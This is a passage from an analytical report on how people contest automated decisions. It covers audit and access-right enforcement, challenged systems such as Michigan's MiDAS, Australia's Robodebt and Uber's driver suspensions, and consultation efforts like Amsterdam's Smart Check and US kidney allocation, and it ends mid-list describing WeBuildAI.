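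The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. But all 32 were included because researchers or campaigners had already found their published audits, so neither review could show how many other employers should have published audits but hadn't.

In its reply, the department said, accurately, that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but evidence would be scarce whether or not employers were complying. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It also promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, either of which could help establish whether the law covers a tool. However, it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully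 investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints.

A lack of resources may now be less of an excuse for weak enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority and has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. For this law, the best use of those resources would be to ask a random sample of employers with no posted audit how they rank applicants.

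New York City has a similar problem with its own software. It relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The latest annual list contains a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or using more AI.

### Asking for the explanation

Europeans who suspect that a system judged them can ask under the GDPR's right of access. The most direct study of what they get is *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022). It surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 countries, received completed answers from 21, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. Respondents thought that companies should provide most of the kinds of information they were asked about, including the logic of a decision and its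 consequences. In practice, companies rarely or never provided most of it.

These impressions date from 2020 and 2021 and come from regulators and campaigners, who mostly hear about requests that went wrong. The EU Court of Justice has since ruled in CK's favour and specified what an explanation must contain, which makes it harder for companies to claim that the duty is unclear.

Counts of actual replies to requests for personal data are also discouraging, though they aren't specific to AI decisions. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, covers 121 requests connected with the group's own cases since 2018. Only 20 received a satisfactory reply, while 65 received an incomplete one and 36 received none. noyb counted at most two complaints per company so that a few bad companies couldn't dominate the figures. But it brings cases against companies that it believes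 have broken the law, and it was using the figures to oppose a plan to restrict the right of access. The average company is therefore probably better than these figures suggest, though the average person may not get better replies, because noyb has lawyers and can keep writing. TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat still hadn't answered fully after several reminders.

In *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018), volunteers sent more than a hundred requests and found widespread non-compliance, although some of the rights they used had existed for decades. A later review by 30 European supervisory authorities covered 1,185 organisations. Heise online's *GDPR* reports that the inspectors found some organisations demanding identity documents without good reason, or relying too heavily on exceptions to reject requests automatically. Custers and Heijne mention high fees as another obstacle,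 and the Dutch authority fined one organisation €830,000 in 2020 for charging them.

We can't tell how many people could have contested a decision, even from noyb's 20 satisfactory replies. A company can send someone all the data it holds on her without explaining how it used the data to reject her. A better study would start with people whom a system had rejected. Researchers would record how long each reply took, then ask an independent expert whether the reply identified the data used, gave a reason specific enough to dispute, and included a contact.

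### Regulators turn to recruitment

In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. It says the action will focus on tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and the related right of access. This follows a 2026 action, announced in *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, on whether organisations tell people that their data is being processed.

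Unlike the Cornell students, who could only read websites, the authorities can demand internal records. The Dutch fine against Uber shows how much difference this can make. According to the EDPB, the fine was for giving insufficient information on profiling as well as for the automated suspensions.

Employers will presumably reply that a recruiter made the final decision, as they do in New York. An authority could test this claim with the software's logs. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiters open 40 files. They may have chosen carefully among those 40, but no human considered the other 960, regardless of the company's policy on human involvement. If the recruiters drew strongly on the ranking, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the ranking itself could count as the decision.

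National authorities join the action voluntarily, so applicants in some countries may see no investigation. The Board plans to start "in the course of 2027", which gives employers some time to write a proper notice beforehand.

### When the stated reason is accurate but useless

The reason a person receives may not be the one they should contest. The lender in the earlier example scores people on income and overdue accounts. It rejects the applicant who earns $40,000 and has three overdue accounts, and gives the stock reason "insufficient income". This is true, because she would have passed with an income of $52,500. But the three accounts might belong to a stranger with the same name, and without them she would have got the loan. In that case, she might check her income, see that the lender has it right, and give up without contesting the accounts.

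An auditor who compared the letter with the scoring formula would find nothing false in the letter. The auditor would also have to check whether the letter mentions every item in the applicant's file that could have changed the result if it were wrong. That requires access to the file and the formula, so a collection of rejection letters isn't enough.

Social media users face a similar difficulty with the notices that EU law requires platforms to send them. These notices should state whether software was involved, but Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistencies in platforms' records that suggest these statements are unreliable.

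Freelancers may not have a decision to ask about. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes workers whose invitations gradually stop. Demand may have fallen, clients may prefer someone else, or the platform may have ranked them lower. To tell these apart, a worker would need dated records of changes in her ranking and of the work available at the time.

### Deployers' reasons for saying little

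Deployers have four main defences for giving explanations that lack detail, but none of them excuses a failure to give notice. A company can tell applicants that software will rank them without revealing its formula or anyone else's data.

Trade secrecy was the defence that Custers and Heijne heard about most. Dun & Bradstreet used it against CK, relying on an Austrian provision that Covington describes in *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025). Some secrets deserve protection, because a credit bureau's weights may be most of what it has to sell. But CK could point to a contradiction in her assessment without seeing the formula, and the New York reports similarly give selection rates without the weights. Employers there who withhold an audit they have already paid for seem more likely to be afraid of lawsuits than of competitors.

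The risk of gaming is a better reason to hide a ranking's exact weights than to hide its main factors. EU rules require online marketplaces to disclose their main ranking criteria, but not details that would let people manipulate the results. Upwork tells freelancers that its Job Success Score affects their place in searches, and Taskrabbit lists availability, location and price among its factors. Both companies evidently think they can publish this much and still run a usable ranking. If a freelancer learned that her ranking fell on 3 May because of one disputed review, she would have something to contest, and the explanation would do little to help anyone else cheat.

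Telling someone how the system treated similar applicants could compromise those applicants' privacy. The New York reports avoid this problem by publishing totals for whole groups, but auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers give unreliable results. They omitted 20% of the ratios that Wright and colleagues examined. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups, so members of those groups learned least about how the tools treated them. An authority or court could instead examine the individual records in confidence.

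The last defence is that nobody can explain the model. In a law article with the same title as Vredenburgh's, Dirutigliano and Baldini distinguish three kinds of model: those a company keeps secret, those only experts can follow, and those too complex for anyone to follow. Only the last kind makes a full explanation impossible. They add that a model may use correlations that make no sense to the person judged. For example, one study found that dog owners were worse credit risks, a factor that a lender could explain in one sentence but might well prefer not to.

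Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that when a system really is too complex to explain, platforms that manage workers admit this, describe how they built and tested the system, and publish examples of similar inputs that led to different results. A suspended driver would not get a specific reason this way, but she could look for a pattern in the examples, and the admission would help her argue that a person should decide her case.

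## Case histories of harmful systems that affected people challenged

Audits can show that applicants got no notice or a useless reason, but not what would have happened if they had objected. The best evidence on that comes from systems that people did challenge. The cases below come from unemployment insurance, welfare, ride-hailing, schools and home care. Most of these systems used fixed rules or ordinary statistics, without machine learning.

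### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When employers' wage records didn't match what a claimant had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, was found by default to have committed fraud. Some answers led to the same finding even if the claimant indicated that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took tax refunds and wages from people who didn't pay.

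MiDAS created many of the mismatches itself by spreading a person's income evenly over each quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks, truthfully reporting no income. MiDAS would divide her $6,000 by the quarter's 13 weeks and calculate that she had earned about $460 in every week she claimed.

Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she had little reason to check by then, and a year later it demanded $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while considering bankruptcy. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. But the agency had removed from its questionnaire a warning that not responding would count as fraud, and had ignored a consultant's advice to have an examiner review the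 software's decisions.

The agency claimed that staff had been involved in some of these cases. One of its witnesses testified that an examiner had decided the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the log showed that the software had moved her file through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that lawyers found neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a person who attended hearings on these accusations complains of travelling to them only to see the case dismissed. A dismissal cleared the claimant but did not change the system's rules. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge.

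The agency turned off the automatic findings that August, 22 months after they began. It had been under pressure that year from the backlog, bad press and a federal lawsuit, and it's hard to say which mattered most. A later state law banned fraud findings based only on mismatches a computer had identified.

The agency then re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed, which makes this history unusually informative. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports the results.

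| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | Not part of the review |
| Not appealed, decided entirely by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Not appealed, started by computer and referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Only about 7% of the cases had gone through an appeal. The review reversed roughly 44,000 others, so even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about one in ten wrong findings.

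The widely quoted error rate of 93% (Associated Press, 2017) came from an earlier stage of the review. Even at the lower final rate, about 34,000 automatic findings were wrong. Cases that staff had handled had a lower error rate of 44%, which is still terrible for accusations of fraud. The software may also have referred different kinds of cases to staff, which could explain some of the difference.

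The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments, but it had no way to determine intent, and the agency still let it issue fraud accusations.

Compensation took much longer than switching off the automatic findings, and some people lost homes or went bankrupt in the meantime. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. Claimants had brought a separate class action in 2015, but a judge did not give final approval to the $20 million settlement until January 2024. About 3,200 people qualified (Bridge Michigan, 2024). More would have qualified if the state's supreme court had not excluded anyone from whom the agency first collected money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

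### Australia's averaged debts

The Australian government made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which it piloted in 2015 and automated in 2016, compared tax records with the income that people on welfare had reported each fortnight. If someone couldn't supply old payslips, the agency divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. The scheme, which Vredenburgh used as an example, followed a fixed rule and was unlawful, because entitlement depended on what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

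Recipients noticed almost at once, and in early 2017 volunteers began collecting their stories online under the name #NotMyDebt. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted his decisions in the individual cases but kept using averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at his level, so other recipients couldn't cite them. An appeal would have led to a published ruling, but the department didn't appeal.

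Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then looked for a case that a court would decide. It backed Madeleine Masterton in early 2019, but the agency cancelled her debt before a judge could rule. Victoria Legal Aid then backed Deanna Amato. In November 2019, more than three years after the automated scheme began, the government conceded that her debt was invalid. Days earlier, it had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

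In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million and settled a class action for another A$112 million. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the Robodebt plan was probably unlawful. Robodebt was already over, but what the Commission uncovered helped the victims reopen their claim. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

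### Uber's suspended drivers

Two groups of drivers challenged Uber, one through the courts and the other through a regulator. Between 2018 and 2022, the company's software suspended drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. Drivers found out when they could no longer work, and often couldn't tell what they were accused of. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the messages sent to three of the four drivers in the main court case gave no details.

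Those four workers had permanently lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Worker Info Exchange, which helps platform workers obtain their data, supported them in suing Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber replied that its software used dozens of rules only to flag suspicious behaviour, and that two employees then confirmed each case. The first court accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, according to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers.

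The Court of Appeal found that for three of the drivers the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that employees in Kraków had decided remotely without hearing from the drivers, and that Uber hadn't shown how qualified those employees were. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him first, which made human involvement plausible. We can't tell from the interview whether Uber was right about the fraud.

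The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, including the main factors and their weight. Six months later a lower court found that Uber hadn't done so for two drivers. The penalty for not complying was rising by €4,000 a day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the drivers' union involved in the case, Uber had described only the human review that the Court of Appeal had already dismissed.

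In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) considers the April rulings a partial victory. The court rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy, but it limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, so the right would not have applied if a human had been genuinely involved.

The second group, more than 170 drivers, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) in 2020 through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because of where Uber is based. It issued three fines, listed in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026): €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU, and €824.99 million in August 2026 for the automated suspensions.

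Uber is appealing the last fine. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority says that software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

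The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority hasn't published a total. A small number could justify a smaller fine, but it wouldn't make the practice legal. The Court of Appeal had already rejected Uber's claim that humans had meaningfully reviewed the permanent deactivations of three drivers accused of fraud. That ruling doesn't settle what happened to drivers with low ratings, which will presumably be an issue in the appeal.

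Uber changed the suspension system before it was fined. It told ABC News that it had "discontinued" the policies years ago (*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the authority agrees the conduct has stopped. The complaint and the lawsuits were already under way when Uber made the change and may have prompted it, but Uber could also have had unrelated reasons.

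None of this settled how Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides, which affects every driver on the platform, not just the relatively few who are deactivated. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a new Dutch class action, alleges that Uber still does both automatically and trains machine learning models on drivers' data. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data now earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. This estimate is preliminary and comes from one side of the lawsuit.

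### Houston's secret teacher scores

Houston's school district rated teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with those predicted by a statistical model called EVAAS. From 2011, it used these ratings to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS owned the model and kept its code secret.

Teachers couldn't check their own scores. Each score depended partly on other teachers' results, so the district said that correcting one would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's. Individual appeals were close to useless, even for teachers who could prove a mistake in their data.

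The teachers' union and several of its members sued in 2014. Their expert got limited access to the code but couldn't reproduce the scores. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected most of their claims but allowed one to go to trial, because teachers could be dismissed over scores they had no meaningful way to check. The judge didn't rule that the scores were wrong. That October the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. Its board had already failed to renew the contract with SAS in 2016, so the settlement mainly prevented a similar system from replacing the old one.

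### Formulas for home care

In January 2016 Arkansas began using software, instead of nurses' judgment, to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could receive. Nurses asked each person a long list of questions, and the software used the answers to sort them into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

People noticed the cuts to their care hours, but the nurses couldn't explain them. Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, who heard from many clients at once, obtained the formula and found mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. They won in state court on a different ground, that the state had adopted the formula without giving the public proper notice, and in May 2018 a judge barred its use. This was essentially Citron's argument that officials make new rules when they write policy into software.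 The state brought in a different assessment in 2019, so the ruling did not guarantee that people would get their former hours back.

Idaho used a statistical formula to cut support for adults with developmental disabilities, and called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012, and a court ordered the state to disclose the formula. The data behind it turned out to be badly flawed. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's method violated due process, and Idaho agreed to develop a new one in a settlement the following year.

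### Why fixed rules still matter

| System | Method | What came before the change | Time in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Appeals backlog, press, federal lawsuit | 22 months | Staff make fraud findings; agency reviewed old cases |
| Robodebt | Fixed averaging rule | Legal aid test case | Over 3 years after automation | Averaging ended; refunds and compensation |
| Uber suspensions | Fraud rules and rating cut-offs | Regulatory complaint and lawsuits | About 4 years | Uber stopped the practice; fine under appeal |
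| Houston teacher scores | Statistical model | Union lawsuit; contract not renewed | About 5 years | No dismissals based on unverifiable scores |
| Arkansas care hours | Classification formula | Legal aid lawsuit | Over 2 years | Different assessment |
| Idaho care budgets | Statistical formula | Class action | About 5 years until the ruling | State agreed to develop a new method |

As far as the evidence shows, the challenged decisions in these cases didn't depend on machine learning. The cases are still relevant because much of what went wrong had little to do with the technique. Whether a fixed rule or a neural network flags a claimant, she can't answer a questionnaire she never sees, and a reviewer who spends a few seconds on her file is little help.

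These cases probably make learned models look easier to challenge than they are. Lawyers could explain Robodebt's fault in a sentence and show that it broke the law, but a learned model might contain no single rule to attack. The best precedent for challenging one is the Houston case, where teachers made progress by objecting that nobody could verify the scores, without having to find the error.

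### Fixing a file and stopping a system

Individual appeals mostly fixed only the case being appealed. Michigan dropped cases at hearings and Australia cancelled debts, but both kept sending out new accusations. A deployer that wants to keep its system has reason to concede the strongest cases, because doing so loses it little and avoids a ruling that would apply to everyone. Hundreds of thousands of other people still had debts after Masterton got what she had asked for.

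Individual cases can still matter. Amato's case concerned one person's debt, but it ended averaging because her lawyers sought a ruling on the method and the government could no longer defend it. In Michigan and Arkansas, lawyers spotted the common fault by representing people one at a time. The effect of individual cases depends on whether somebody connects them and has the money and legal standing to challenge the rule behind them. Unions, legal aid offices and campaign groups did that here, but a rejected job applicant usually has nobody who can.

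A serious drawback of organised challenges is the time they take. The French drivers waited six years for a decision on their suspensions, and a fine doesn't compensate them. A Swiss group that helped them obtain their data is preparing a separate claim for damages. Even in Michigan, where the practice ended fairly quickly, the software had already produced tens of thousands of wrong findings. A court could prevent much of this harm by ordering a system suspended while a case is pending, but the judge would have to grant the order before knowing whether the system was at fault.

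### Challenges that failed, and systems that may have worked

These cases are famous because the systems failed and the challengers had some success, so we can't use them to estimate how often challenges succeed. Deployers also drop some systems before there is a scandal, as Amsterdam did with a model for checking welfare applications. We can at least look for cases that turned out differently.

In one case over MiDAS itself, Cahoo and other claimants sued two agency supervisors and the companies that had helped build the system in federal court. A judge refused to let them represent a class, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled for the supervisors. Sutton (2023) explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that by then the case covered only people to whom the state had offered several procedural protections before it took away any benefits. They hadn't shown that those procedures violated clearly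 established law. Claimants in state court won $20 million over the same software, so a challenge to a very bad system can still fail if it names the wrong defendant or relies on the wrong legal theory.

Florida teachers also lost a case that looked at least as strong as Houston's. Some of their ratings depended on the test results of pupils or subjects they didn't teach. A federal appeals court upheld the system in 2015 because the state could rationally have believed it would improve schools. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis objected to a secret risk score that a judge had considered when sentencing him. The state's supreme court allowed such scores in 2016, provided judges received written warnings about the scores' limits. Both courts found the systems lawful without finding that they worked well.

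Challenges that stopped a good system are harder to find. MiDAS was partly useful, since about 6,000 of its fully automatic fraud findings were upheld on review. Michigan kept MiDAS and stopped only the automatic findings, so the billions of dollars it later lost to fraudsters during the pandemic are weak evidence that it had given up a valuable defence. An audit of those losses found payments to people who were dead or in prison, which an agency can check for without presuming that everyone who misses a deadline is guilty.

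After the pandemic cancelled England's exams in 2020, the regulator set grades with a formula based largely on schools' past results and on how teachers ranked their pupils. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and within four days the government let them have their teachers' grades instead. This challenge may have moved so much faster than the others because students all received their results on the same morning and could compare them.

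The formula kept grades close to those of earlier years, which was one of its main purposes. After the reversal, the share of top grades rose from about 28% to about 38%, so the replacement was more generous and may have been less accurate overall. But a strong student at a school with weak past results had good reason to object to a formula that lowered her grade because of those results. Nobody can check which of her two grades was right, because she never sat the exam.

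## Case studies of consulting affected people about a system

The drivers, claimants and students in those cases objected to systems that had already judged them. A deployer that consults people beforehand can hear similar objections before the system does any damage, but it can also ignore them. The cases below therefore matter mainly for how the deployer responded.

### How far each kind of consultation binds the deployer

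*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the usual standard for judging consultation. Sherry Arnstein, a former US housing official, drew on federal programmes such as urban renewal to rank ways of involving residents on eight rungs, by how much power residents gained. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to change residents' minds. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. Even at placation, the highest of these, residents can advise but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three rungs, residents negotiate with officials (partnership), hold most of the decision-making seats (delegated power) or run the programme (citizen control).

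The common forms of consultation fit roughly as follows.

| Form | What happens | Usual rung |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period | The deployer publishes a plan and anyone can respond | Consultation |
| Workshop | Invited people discuss the system for a few hours | Consultation |
| Advisory council | A standing group gives advice, sometimes unasked | Placation |
| Citizens' jury | Randomly chosen residents hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations | Placation, unless the deployer promises in advance to follow them |
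| Co-design | Participants and designers develop the system together | Partnership if participants can negotiate over the result; consultation if they only choose between the designers' options |

Arnstein thought consultation could be a legitimate step towards more power, but called consultation alone a "sham" because nothing guarantees that officials will take people's views into account.

Giving people more power, a higher rung on Arnstein's ladder, doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the early 1960s the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner had four dialysis machines and far more patients than they could treat. He let a committee of local laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, choose among the patients whom doctors considered suitable. This was close to what Arnstein calls delegated power, but the committee seems to have favoured working men with families, and it shut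 down after a public outcry. Its members also weren't patients, and Arnstein's ladder is little help in deciding which citizens should get the power.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while catching a larger share of faulty applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

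The city took more care than most. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm that is fairly easy to understand. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, an external privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the system.

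The Participation Council did not. This was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and two more meetings failed to win it over. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council had three main objections:

- treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory;
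- processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate (the council put fraudulent applications at about 3%);
- the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city accepted part of the first objection and dropped age and some other variables, but it carried on with the model. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder, because the council could influence which variables the model used but not whether the city built it.

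Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the plan, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. They had reason to be afraid, since a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. De Koning was probably right that no redesign would have satisfied the council, but its clear rejection was still a useful answer to the city's question of whether the plan was acceptable.

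The disproportionality argument is harder to assess. Caseworkers already screened everyone, so applicants would face suspicion with or without the model. Caseworkers sent about 7% of applicants to investigators, more than half of them needlessly. A model that reduced these needless referrals would have helped applicants. The council's members didn't believe it would, and the pilot's results mostly supported their view.

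### Measuring Smart Check's bias

Before the pilot, the city tested the model on recent applications and found that it treated foreigners worse by some measures of unfairness but not others. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
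| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the second measure, the model disadvantaged foreigners, who were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. On the third, it disadvantaged Dutch people, because flags against them were more often wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model generally can't treat them equally on every such measure. The city chose the second because it cared most about spreading the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice seems sensible, but it is a moral one, and the people who would bear the burden were well placed to help make it.

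The city then gave less weight in training to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made errors, and more weight to those in which they hadn't. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But parents were already more likely than everyone else to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew.

In the live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners, and women were 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations mostly rose, with little improvement in how often they uncovered a problem. According to the city's platform, however, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing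 because it explains its figures and suggests a cause. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, so the model predicted far too many problems among ordinary applicants. A stricter cut-off could have fixed that, but not the bias.

The 22% gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in six. This may be why the city called its bias analysis inconclusive. De Koning said the city couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted perhaps another year of testing.

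### What stopped the model, and what replaced it

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The elected city council backed him the following April. He later said that he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

The city says on its platform that the Participation Council played a crucial role in the model's development and that the elected councillors shared its concerns. But the city ended the project only 20 months after the Participation Council advised it to stop. In the meantime, the city had obtained results from real applicants, and an outside adviser, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, had also recommended ending the project. The consultation may have made politicians more alert to bias, but it didn't stop the model on its own.

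Applicants didn't clearly end up better off, either. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, though its own tests had found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

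The city spent roughly €535,000 on Smart Check, but she and other advocates would have preferred it to work on excessive paperwork and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. People consulted about one model can't choose a different project, even though that may be what they want most.

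### Who gets a kidney

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and a national algorithm allocates about 15,000 a year from deceased donors. The transplant network rewrote the algorithm between about 2003 and 2014. David Robinson describes the process in his book *Voices in the Code* and in a talk at Data & Society, a research institute. He considers it a rare case of laypeople helping to shape an algorithm that decides something important.

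Besides the comment period, patients have a say through the board that approves the algorithm. The network's current rules reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. This gives them a real share of power, but the other members can outvote them.

The first proposal would have given each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life. Many doctors liked it because it counted every year equally. At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that the rule would punish him for looking after himself. The longer he kept his kidneys working, the older he would be when he needed a transplant, and the less chance he would have of getting one. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same problem.

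An independent group of analysts simulated the proposal and found that it would have tripled the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half. The network dropped the proposal.

The second proposal reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest and gave the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government objected that matching by age would break the law against age discrimination. The version adopted in 2014 kept the rule for the best fifth but allocated most other kidneys mainly by waiting time.

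Robinson suggests that Grawe's appeal helped defeat the first proposal. The appeal can't have been enough on its own, because Stanford HAI describes a similar proposal from 2008, a year after he spoke. The simulation gave the committees a precise picture of the harm he had described, and government lawyers, not patients, ruled out the second proposal. Still, Grawe had pointed out how the rule would look to someone who had done everything right, which the average number of life-years gained doesn't measure.

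### How the new kidney rules changed outcomes

The rewrite also changed the start of a patient's waiting time from the date they joined the transplant list to the date they began dialysis. For example, two patients might both have begun dialysis in 2008, but one had a good doctor and joined the list at once, while the other joined in 2012. In 2014, the old rules would have credited the first with six years of waiting and the second with two. The new rules credit both with six.

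This helped people with poor access to healthcare, who were disproportionately Black. Robinson reports that the racial gap in a listed patient's monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014. This effect on patients is stronger evidence than most consultations produce. But it doesn't show how much patients contributed, because doctors, statisticians and officials also shaped the rules. Some of the improvement may also have been temporary, because people with many years of previously uncounted dialysis moved to the front of the list.

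The figures leave out anyone who never reached the waiting list. In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that barriers to joining it remain. Participants in the decade of debate hardly discussed geography, although the typical wait in some groups of states was more than twice as long as in others. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a nearby organ from New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there. Within days of her lawsuit, the network had to abandon the old geographic boundaries for lungs, and it later replaced them for kidneys too.

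It is hard to say whether the consultation made the algorithm serve patients better overall, because giving a kidney to one patient means another goes without it. The final version was better for older patients than the first proposal, but it probably saved fewer years of life in total. Robinson calls the result a compromise that nobody fully wanted but that people could accept. That may be the most a consultation can achieve when the decision is about whose lives to save.

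### Letting models vote on food donations

WeBuildAI went further by having participants build the decision rule. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) developed the framework with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that need it. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and the nearest one often isn't the neediest.

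Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all took part. The method worked in stages:

1. Each participant repeatedly chose between two possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty and other features.
2. From those choices, software learned a model of her priorities. She could also set the weights of the features herself.
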